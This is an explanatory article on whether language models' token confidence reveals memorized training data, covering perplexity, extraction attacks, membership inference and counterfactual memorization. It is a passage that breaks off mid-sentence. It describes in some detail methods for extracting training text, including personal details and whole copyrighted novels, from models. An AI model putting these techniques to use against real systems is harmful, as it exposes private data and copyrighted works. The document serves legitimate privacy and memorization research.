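# Can token confidence distinguish memorized specifics from general competence in language models?

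## What is token confidence, and what can make it high?

Token confidence is the probability that a language model gives to one particular next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a particular context. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each token that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes the parameters by having the network repeatedly predict the next token in an enormous body of text.

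If a model assigns 99% probability to the next word of a novel, it may have stored the novel, or it may have learned a fact from which the word follows. A competent model of English would also predict many words in any novel without having seen the book. Researchers who study what models retain from their training data would like to know whether the probability alone can distinguish these explanations.

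### From a context to a probability

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of about 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which software might split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. Everything a model can output comes from a fixed vocabulary, generally of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens.

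The network takes in the context (all the tokens so far) and turns it into a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position. Its last layer then compares this state with a learned set of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which yields one score per token. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, a step that Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, write out like this:

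probability of token v = exp(score of v) ÷ sum of exp(score of u) over every token u in the vocabulary

Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. Even an absurd continuation therefore gets some probability. Confidence is always relative to the alternatives, because one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example in which a model, given the context "So long and thanks for", assigns these probabilities to the next token: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If "all" comes next, it is added to the context and the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

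To produce text, software picks a token from each distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it would write "all" every time, even though the model gave that word a probability of only 0.44. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write "all" about 44 times in 100. Other methods fall between these two. Temperature divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, and a constant below 1 increases the most probable token's advantage. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the top tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Greedy output shows which token was most probable, but not whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99.

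Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. For the four words above, it is about 1.21 using natural logarithms. Since exp(1.21) is about 3.4, the distribution is roughly as uncertain as one with 3.4 equally likely options. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, stress that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 but the next word in the document is "Lyon", both the entropy and the token confidence of "Lyon" are low.

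### Scoring a whole passage

Multiplying the token probabilities along a passage gives its sequence probability, the chance of sampling exactly that passage. Researchers usually split a text into a prefix, which they feed to the model, and a suffix, on which they test it. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* that the most common length for each is 50 tokens.

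The probability of a suffix given its prefix can be computed without generating any text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, run the prefix and suffix through the model together in a single pass, which produces a probability distribution for the next token at every position. They look up the probability of each token that actually comes next in the book, whether or not the model ranked it first, and combine the results. This is called teacher forcing. In practice, they add the logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a computer handles a sum of logarithms more accurately than a product of many small numbers. A log-probability is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones.

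A model can be confident in each token of a passage and still be unlikely to reproduce the whole passage. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, the full suffix has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so sampling would produce it about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.6, which is more than 100 times higher. The total log-probabilities are −5.27 and −0.50, respectively.

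Length matters just as much. Cooper and colleagues point out that 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only 0.0027%. To compare passages of different lengths, researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities or its reciprocal, perplexity. A mean of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 1.11, and a mean of 0.99 gives 1.01. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. Perplexity is closely related to entropy, but *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) distinguishes perplexity, which measures how well a model fits a reference text, from entropy, which describes the breadth of the model's own output.

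An average can hide a token to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01. The sequence probability is about 0.006 and the average token probability (the geometric mean) is about 0.90, almost the same as for a 50-token passage with 0.9 throughout. If the low-probability token is a surname or a sum of money, it may be the only specific detail in the sentence, and the average doesn't show that the model failed to predict it.

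Sequence probability has a literal meaning, the chance that the model generates that exact sequence. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses it to estimate how many times a user would have to query a model before a given training passage became likely to appear. For the end of the famous "careless people" sentence in *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues measured a probability of 35.2% on Llama 1 30B, an open model from Meta. The model would therefore produce all 32 tokens in about one try in three, which implies an average token probability of roughly 0.97. This figure applies when sampling from the top 40 tokens at each step. Under that rule, a single token outside the top 40 makes the probability of the whole passage zero.

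### Four sources of high confidence

At least four things could lead a model to assign a token a probability of 0.97. The prompts that follow are invented examples.

Token confidence can be high because the model has memorized a passage. For example, a village newsletter might print the odd motto "The heron of Mill Street keeps eleven brass keys and one regret" in every issue, with hundreds of issues in the training data. Thousands of nouns could follow "one" in English, and no fact about herons favours "regret". If a model gives "regret" a probability of 0.97, the likely reason is verbatim memorization: it holds information about this specific passage that makes it reproduce the exact wording more readily than it otherwise would. This definition implies a comparison with a model that never saw the motto, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization.

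A learned fact can also make token confidence high. For example, a model may assign high probability to "Canberra" after "Australia's parliament meets in the city of". The model draws on an association between a subject and an attribute, so the answer should survive rewording of the prompt, which the motto probably would not. Jurafsky and Martin describe how models learn such associations just by predicting the last words of sentences like "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". Whether confident answers are also correct is a matter of calibration. The learned facts can also be private. Satvaty and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorization from entity-level memorization, and their example is a model that reveals a man's phone number in a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data.

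Token confidence can also be high because almost any capable model would get the continuation, such as "rain" after "She put up her umbrella because it had started to". Grammar, spelling, counting and stock phrases all belong here, and they account for many tokens. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as it worked through competition mathematics problems. They found that 50.64% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The tokens with the lowest entropy were typically word endings, bits of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. A novelist's prose is surely less regular than a model's own reasoning, so the share is unlikely to be the same for books. Low-entropy tokens may not all be filler, either. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews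 work on such reasoning traces and finds that researchers disagree about whether these tokens carry syntax or meaning.

General competence includes knowledge of both grammar and what people are likely to say. Models favour grammatical tokens over ungrammatical ones in the vast majority of cases, according to Chang and Bergen's survey. But *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability of a sentence also depends on how likely people are to want to express its message. For example, people mostly talk about one moon, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge".

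Finally, confidence may be high because the answer is already in the prompt. Suppose a text reads "Ilse Varnhagen boarded at noon. The steward wrote down her name, Ilse", and the next word is "Varnhagen". The model can copy the surname from the first sentence, even though the passenger is invented and training can have taught it nothing about her. Part of the mechanism is well understood. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that when the context contains A followed by B and then A again, network components called induction heads favour B. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. This figure is only an upper bound on copying, since many of those tokens must be commas and words like "the".

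These sources mix freely within a sentence. An example is "Ilse Varnhagen moved to Canberra, the capital of Australia, and callers can reach Varnhagen on 555 0142." The "of" after "capital" is ordinary phrasing, "Australia" is a fact, and the second "Varnhagen" is copied from earlier in the sentence. Only the final digits would require the model to have retained something about this person, since the format of a phone number is general knowledge. A single token can also have two sources. "Canberra, the capital of Australia" is both true and a common phrase, so a model could predict "Australia" from either the fact or the familiar wording.

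*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that memorized passages tend to have predictable continuations, so predictability and memorization often occur together and should not be treated as competing explanations for high confidence. The study adds that a predictable prompt may simply begin a common template, from which a model can reconstruct the rest. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Four short sections still scored high, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had very probably memorized those words from other sources.

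In one experiment, confidence did differ at first depending on what caused the model to repeat itself. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made models from the open Pythia family produce loops of text that were identical token for token in two conditions. In one, the model began repeating itself after an ordinary sentence. In the other, the prompt already contained the repeated words. The model started out with much lower confidence in the second condition, and different attention heads (the parts of the network that relate one position in the text to others) were largely responsible for the repetition. After several repetitions, however, both conditions had settled at high probability and low entropy, so the probabilities then gave little indication of which condition had produced the text.

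What there is to delete from a model depends on the source of its confidence. A stored passage is a plausible target. Lowering the probability of "rain" after a mention of an umbrella would damage the model's English and remove nothing private, and a name copied from the prompt was never in the parameters. There can be pressing reasons to delete something. Models have given out email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, and Cooper and colleagues note that US courts, which can order the destruction of infringing copies, could in principle order the destruction of a model that contains one. Similarly, an auditor who treats high confidence on a page of a book as proof that the model learned from the book would be counting clichés as evidence, though the model could have learned them elsewhere.

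### Base models and assistants

This is simplest for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Its probabilities are estimates of how documents continue. The assistants that most people use are trained further. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, which continues training on example requests with suitable responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. An assistant usually also has a system prompt, which is text the software inserts before the user's words without showing it, so the probabilities depend on a longer context than the user can see.

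Post-training can raise confidence without adding any knowledge of the content. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama models by their effective number of next-token choices, calculated from entropy like the 3.4 above. Post-training cut that number by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. They attribute this to post-training steering the model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which already had few likely continuations in the base model. In support of this, they found that giving base models a short assistant-style opening also reduced the number of choices.

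Wang and colleagues found more continuity. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, over 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as for the base model, Qwen3-14B. The two results are compatible, because a model could become more confident everywhere without changing which positions are the most uncertain. A confidence of 0.97 may therefore mean something different in an assistant than in a base model, especially in the first few words of a reply. Cooper and colleagues test only models that continue a text, because a chatbot tends to answer a passage from a novel instead of continuing it. Most researchers who try to extract training text by supplying a prefix do the same.

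## Does ranking text by confidence find memorized training data?

Ranking text by confidence finds memorized passages, but mostly ones that appeared many times in the training data, and it also turns up a lot of text that the model hasn't memorized. For documents that appeared only once or twice, the ranking is barely better than guessing.

### Ranking a model's own output

The best-known early attempt is by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They studied the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web pages. Without a copy of those pages, they generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the model, starting from an empty prompt and sampling each token from the 40 most likely. They then sorted the samples by perplexity and read those with the lowest perplexity,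 in which the model had been most confident.

Some of these samples were training text, including the full MIT software licence and the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, which came up several hundred times. But such licences occurred thousands of times in the training data, so finding them was not difficult. Much of the rest came from no particular document. Some samples listed the numbers from 1 to 100, and many repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over. The model can copy each repeat from the context, so these loops rank high whatever the phrase is.

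The researchers made two changes. To get more varied samples, they either began at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, or prompted the model with five to ten tokens from a web page. They also looked for samples whose probability was high compared with some baseline:

- **A smaller model.** They divided the log-perplexity under the full model by the log-perplexity under a much smaller GPT-2. A small model has less room to store rare passages, but it also finds counting and repetition easy, so those samples fall down the ranking.
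- **zlib.** This standard compression program shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. If the model predicts a sample well but zlib can't compress it much, simple repetition is not the explanation.
- **Lowercase text.** They compared the perplexity of a sample with that of the same sample in lowercase. A memorized headline or error log becomes much harder to predict without its capitals.

Another ranking used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window, to catch memorized fragments inside ordinary prose. Counting the two sizes of smaller model separately, there were six rankings for each of three sampling methods. From the top 1,000 samples in each of the 18 combinations, the researchers picked 100 and searched the web for them, and OpenAI staff checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) were unique memorized examples. The table gives the number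 of memorized samples per 100 candidates.

| Ranking | Sampling from an empty text | Decaying temperature | Web-page prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to lowercase text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Ranking by perplexity alone gave the worst results in every column. The zlib ratio had the most hits, but they tended to be common text such as headlines and licences, and only one was a random-looking string. Rankings that used the two smaller models found 13 and 10 such strings. Across all the rankings, the hits included one person's name, address and phone number, and a random 32-digit identifier that appeared in only one training document.

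These hit rates describe only the top of each ranking. A lot of memorized text probably lay further down, because a model's confidence in a stored passage depends heavily on the prompt. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly wrote the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159", so the shorter prompt elicited only a small part of what the model had memorized.

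Sometimes the ranking is reversed, and lower confidence points to training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of ranking on DNA models and reports an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a set with 39 successful extractions, the AUC was 0.833 when *higher* perplexity, meaning lower confidence, was treated as the sign of training data. One possible reason is that DNA has many repetitive stretches, which a model can predict confidently without copying them from its training data.

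### Extraction from a known prefix

Researchers who have the training data can test a passage directly. In discoverable extraction, they give the model a prefix from a training document, let it continue by greedy decoding, and count a success if the output matches the true suffix exactly. The test takes little compute, but it gives only a yes or no result. That result depends on which token is most probable at each step, so the test fails if the correct token has a probability of 0.45 and another has 0.5.

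*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* describes one such failure. For a passage in the training data of Pythia 12B, the first 36 tokens of the suffix each ranked first in the model's predictions. The 37th ranked second, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the original text. Every later token would have ranked first if decoding had stayed on that text. Sampling from the top 40 tokens reproduces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, but the greedy test counts the passage as not memorized.

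Probabilistic extraction uses this percentage itself, which is the sequence probability of the suffix given the prefix, or p(suffix) for short. The extraction counts as a success if p(suffix) reaches a chosen threshold. The number of attempts N needed to see the suffix at least once with probability q follows from the chance of missing it every time, (1 − p(suffix))ᴺ:

N ≥ log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p(suffix))

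At 16.2%, someone would need 14 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Both tests still require the exact wording. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much near-verbatim extraction this misses. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%. It gave 14.8% to the greedy continuation, which differed only slightly, and 6.7% to another close variant, so the chance of extracting the passage almost word for word was at least 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, counting near copies raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B. A model can split its probability for a stored passage among several slightly different versions, so the probability of any one version understates what the model has retained.

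### Whole books in open-weight models

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues ran probabilistic extraction on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. Half were a random sample. The researchers chose the other half, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

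They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, about ten characters at a time, which gave roughly 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens in each window were the prefix and the other 50 were the suffix. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 87%. Coverage was the share of a book's characters that were in at least one extracted suffix.

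Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage was 91% when the suffix probability had to be at least 1%, 75% at a threshold of 10%, and 43% at 50%. At the 1% threshold, the older Llama 1 65B covered 25% of the book and Pythia 12B covered 0.4%. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

A model that can reproduce most of a book in separate pieces can't necessarily produce it in one go, so the researchers tested this. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They otherwise supplied only a chapter heading each time the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced nearly the entire novel. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992.

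An average over many books would not have shown these results. For random sequences from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. But coverage can depend on prefix length, so low coverage doesn't prove that a model memorized none of a book. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* had about 12.5% coverage with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

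General competence in English does not seem to explain these probabilities. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹³ per cent, except those in the copyright notice and popular quotations. This is at least twelve orders of magnitude below the threshold. A competent model can predict many of a novel's tokens with near certainty, but almost any 50 tokens of new prose include several that nobody could guess. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each are enough to reduce the probability of the whole suffix to 10⁻¹⁰ or less.

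A high probability for 50 exact tokens of distinctive prose is therefore strong evidence of memorization, although the model may have learned the words from another source, as with the Bible passages in Phi 4. Determining how far the threshold could safely be lowered would require calibrating it against books the model has not seen.

### Repetition and model size

The most likely reason a model stores *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim* is that text from famous books appears in many places online. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had studied the effect of repetition using a single document in GPT-2's training data that listed Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times. They gave the model the start of a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest GPT-2 produced every link they tested that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest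 GPT-2 produced none of the links.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of training text a model reproduces rises with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies in the training data, and of the length of the prompt. Each successive doubling of any one factor therefore adds about the same amount. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the pattern for size and copies in models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. It also found that, among passages with few duplicates, models are less likely to memorize the structurally complex ones.

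Model size is a poor predictor of memorization when comparing models from different developers. In the book study, Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of the novel *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 4% and 6%. Differences in training data and in the number of passes over it presumably explain much of the gap.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

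Unlike famous novels, most training documents may appear only once in a model's training data. To test whether confidence can identify these documents too, researchers use membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in the training data. They compute a score for the text and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

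loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over all n tokens

A low loss counts as a sign that a text was in the training data. Ranking texts by loss is equivalent to ranking them by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, because that mean equals exp(−loss).

Min-K%, a test from 2023, takes the average only over the least probable tokens:

Min-K%(x) = −(1/m) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the m tokens in the lowest K% by probability

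Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives low probability, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. The two 50-token passages compared earlier, one with every token at 0.9 and the other with one token at 0.01 and 49 at 0.99, have almost the same loss. With K set to 20, Min-K% averages the loss over only the ten least probable tokens in each passage. This gives 0.105 for the first and 0.47 for the second, which is higher because of its one improbable token.

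These tests looked promising in early evaluations, with AUCs above 0.7. But researchers often didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they used dates to separate members from non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. The newer pages mention people, products and events that the training data could not have covered, so they are harder for the model to predict whether or not it has memorized any of the older pages.

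In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed that a membership test's score depends on which non-members are used. They tested Pythia models, whose training data is public and comes with a held-out portion from the same sources. When the members and non-members were Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.516 with the loss test and 0.517 with Min-K%. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the AUCs rose to 0.680 and 0.719. The newer articles also overlapped less with the training data, which contained 13.9% of their seven-word sequences, against more than 30% for the original non-members.

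Topic and style can mislead in the same way as dates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites Das and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the text alone. These classifiers beat the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks. If a classifier can separate training text from other text without using the language model, a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence of what the model has memorized.

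Duan and colleagues found results close to chance almost everywhere on properly matched text. Only GitHub code had AUCs clearly above 0.6. The meaning of "member" was also unclear, because so much of the unseen text overlapped with training text. When they swapped a single random token in a training document, the tests almost never flagged the edited version, although nearly all its content remained.

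### Stronger tests and better matching

Weak results might only mean the tests are crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility at large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 reference models trained on different random halves of the data, so each text was in the training data of some models but not others. They could then check whether the target model's loss on a text was closer to the losses of models trained on that text or to those of the other models.

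With one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the attack more successful, as it does with extraction. In one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth. The attack needs too much compute to run on a commercial model, so its modest success suggests a rough ceiling for tests that use less compute under similar training conditions.

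Two studies from October 2026 use fully open training data and much stricter matching. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared members and non-members matched for quality, date and vocabulary where possible, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance, as expected if the matching worked. They tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Among the tests that need no labelled examples, the old zlib ratio did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and perplexity 0.65.

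The results behind these averages vary sharply by type of text. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on school-style maths problems from the purpose-built collection GSM8K, 0.61 on maths questions from an internet forum, and 0.50 on academic papers. The number of copies in the training data doesn't explain the difference, and the cause is still unclear. When Shi and colleagues removed the matching, scores changed unpredictably. On a collection of maths web pages, the AUC for perplexity rose by 0.29 while the AUC for zlib fell by 0.31.

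Banaei and colleagues controlled which documents the model saw. They reran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, and added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were matched for source, length and how well the model could already predict them. For documents that the model saw once, the AUC was 0.519 with the loss test and 0.527 with Min-K%. No test that used the model alone exceeded 0.566.

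Shi and colleagues probably got different figures because they tested larger models, included text that the models had seen several times, and did not match documents for difficulty. Their scores for the 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary pretraining data were already close to chance, at 0.54 for perplexity and 0.55 for Min-K%. Confidence does very little to distinguish members from non-members when both are equally hard to predict.

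### Why one reading leaves so little trace

Training on a document once makes the model more confident in it. Banaei and colleagues could measure the increase because the Allen Institute had released a model from the same training run without the added documents. On average, a document that went into training gained 0.0221 more in log-probability per token than its partner. That raises the average token probability by about 2%, for example from 0.300 to 0.307. An unseen document on an easier subject might average 0.35, because the differences between texts are much larger than the effect of training on one of them.

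Subtracting the other model's log-probabilities removed most of the differences in difficulty and raised the AUC to 0.767. Even then, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. One obstacle was that the model also improved on documents it had never seen. Most of the added text was scientific papers, and the log-probability of *unseen* papers rose by 0.0421 per token, more than the extra 0.0232 that papers gained from being in training themselves. This general improvement on scientific papers is hard to distinguish from the effect of training on a particular one.

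Models also forget. For documents added early in the run, only about a fifth of the initial boost remained at the end. Documents added late kept more of their boost, but it was smaller to begin with because training makes smaller adjustments near the end.

Repeated exposure makes text easier to detect because the boosts add up. For scientific papers, the total boost grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, reaching 0.73 per token after 32, which doubles the average token probability. At the same 1% false-positive rate, and still with the other model as a baseline, the test caught 6% of papers seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. These percentages are rough because each of the higher exposure levels had only about 100 pairs.

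A passage must be repeated far more often in training to be extractable than to be detectable. Suppose a 50-token passage starts with an average token probability of 0.1, which gives the whole passage a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. One exposure at the measured rate would roughly triple that, which is still far too low for extraction. Reaching the 0.1% threshold from the book study would require an average token probability of 0.87. That would take nearly 100 exposures if gains kept adding up at the same rate. This is a rough estimate for one small model.

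Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their strongest attack rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. They then tried to extract those 713 texts using 50-token prefixes. For the text that was easiest to extract, they calculated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the suffix at least once.

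## Would the model be as confident if it had never seen the text?

Confidence in a passage is a sign of memorization only if the model would have been less confident without that passage in its training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without it. Researchers who have done this found that some passages become much harder to predict, while others remain almost as easy, usually because something very similar is still in the data.

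### Comparing models with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a formula. They define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = average of M(model, x) over models trained with x − average of M(model, x) over models trained without x

M can be any measure of how well a model predicts the text. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy, the share of tokens that the model ranked first given the true preceding text. A text scores 0 if training on it makes no difference. It would score 1 if models predicted every token after training on it and none without that training.

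To estimate how confident a model would be if it had never seen a text, Zhang and colleagues trained many models on random parts of the data, so that the same models served for every text. Hayes and colleagues later did the same for their membership tests. Training two models that differ in only one document works poorly because chance differences between training runs obscure the effect of that document, and every document would need its own pair of models.

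In an invented example, four models each train on a random half of a dataset that includes two documents. One is a web page that begins "Elmbrook is an unincorporated community in Carver County, in the U.S. state of Virginia". The other is the minutes of a village show at which the judges disqualified a nine-kilo marrow for containing a brick.

| Model | Which of the two it saw | Accuracy on the Elmbrook page | Accuracy on the minutes |
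|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | Elmbrook page | 91% | 36% |
| 3 | Minutes | 87% | 90% |
| 4 | Neither | 86% | 34% |

Model 1 predicts both documents equally well, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the models that saw the Elmbrook page average 90.5% on it and the others 86.5%, a difference of 4 points. For the minutes, the averages are 90% and 35%, a difference of 55 points. The gap is smaller for the Elmbrook page because many other pages about small places in Virginia use the same template, while the marrow is mentioned only in the minutes.

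Like greedy decoding, accuracy depends only on which token is most probable, so it doesn't change when the model becomes more confident in a token that already ranked first. The score would reflect such gains if M were log-probability. The increase that Banaei and colleagues measured for documents added to a training run is a counterfactual difference of this kind.

### What 1,200 small models memorized

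Zhang and colleagues applied the method to news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia, using about 2.1 million documents from each. For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters each. Every model saw a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. To check that 400 models were enough, they compared rankings from separate groups of models and found that the rankings already agreed closely when each group had 96 models.

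Documents built from templates scored low. Two stock-market reports with the same wording but different companies, dates and prices each scored about 0.036. Wikipedia's short entries on communities in Virginia, which the Elmbrook page is based on, also scored low.

The highest scores mostly went to text in unusual formats. A news item in all capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe and a page that mixed English with Arabic each scored about 0.58. Reports of particular events, which the researchers most wanted to separate from stock phrases, tended to come just below. An article about a Texas school that suspended a student scored 0.28.

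The hardest texts scored low too, because even the models trained on them could not predict them. A text's score can't exceed the accuracy of the models that saw it, so if they get only 15% of the tokens right, the score is at most 0.15. Scores for very easy texts are also limited, because if models that never saw a text get 90% of the tokens right, training on it can raise accuracy by at most 0.10. The highest scores therefore went to texts of moderate difficulty. A low score points to general competence only if the model also predicts the text well.

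A whole document can also score low even when the model has memorized a detail in it. In the stock-market reports, the specific information is a company name and a few prices. If a model had memorized one price in a 200-token report, the score would rise by only 0.005.

The training conditions favoured memorization. Each model trained on its data 60 times, although its accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about the fifth pass. By the end, the models trained on news predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their training articles and 31.1% in unseen ones, which implies an average score of roughly 0.16. Of the news articles, 85% never scored above 0.2, and only 0.5% stayed below 0.1. A model trained on its data only once would have much lower scores, so the differences between kinds of text are probably a better guide to large models than the scores themselves.

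### How one document affects another

Zhang and colleagues use the same models to measure how leaving one document, x, out of training changes predictions on another, x′. They call this counterfactual influence and calculate it by comparing results on x′ between models trained with x and models trained without it.

For most articles that the researchers had held out of training, no single training document noticeably changed the model's accuracy. The exceptions usually had a closely related article in the training data. One was a Reuters report on an archaeological dig that the collection contained twice, once under an http address and once under https. Training on one copy raised accuracy on both copies by 0.378. The increase was 0.12 for an Associated Press story about Pope Benedict that appeared on two websites in almost the same words, and 0.036 for two differently written reports of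 a turkey recall.

Near-duplicates in the training data also lower a document's score. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Repeated text is, by contrast, easier to extract from a model. The scores fall because the models that count as "trained without" an article have often seen a near-duplicate of it. If an article has ten near-duplicates, the chance that a random 25% of the data contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

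The motto that a village newsletter prints in every issue would therefore score close to zero, even if the model could recite it perfectly. Leaving out one issue would still leave hundreds of others in the data. To test whether the model's confidence comes from the newsletter, researchers would have to remove every copy of the motto.

### Removing a passage everywhere and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this on many thousands of passages at once. They trained models with the GPT-2 design and 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences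 this way. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

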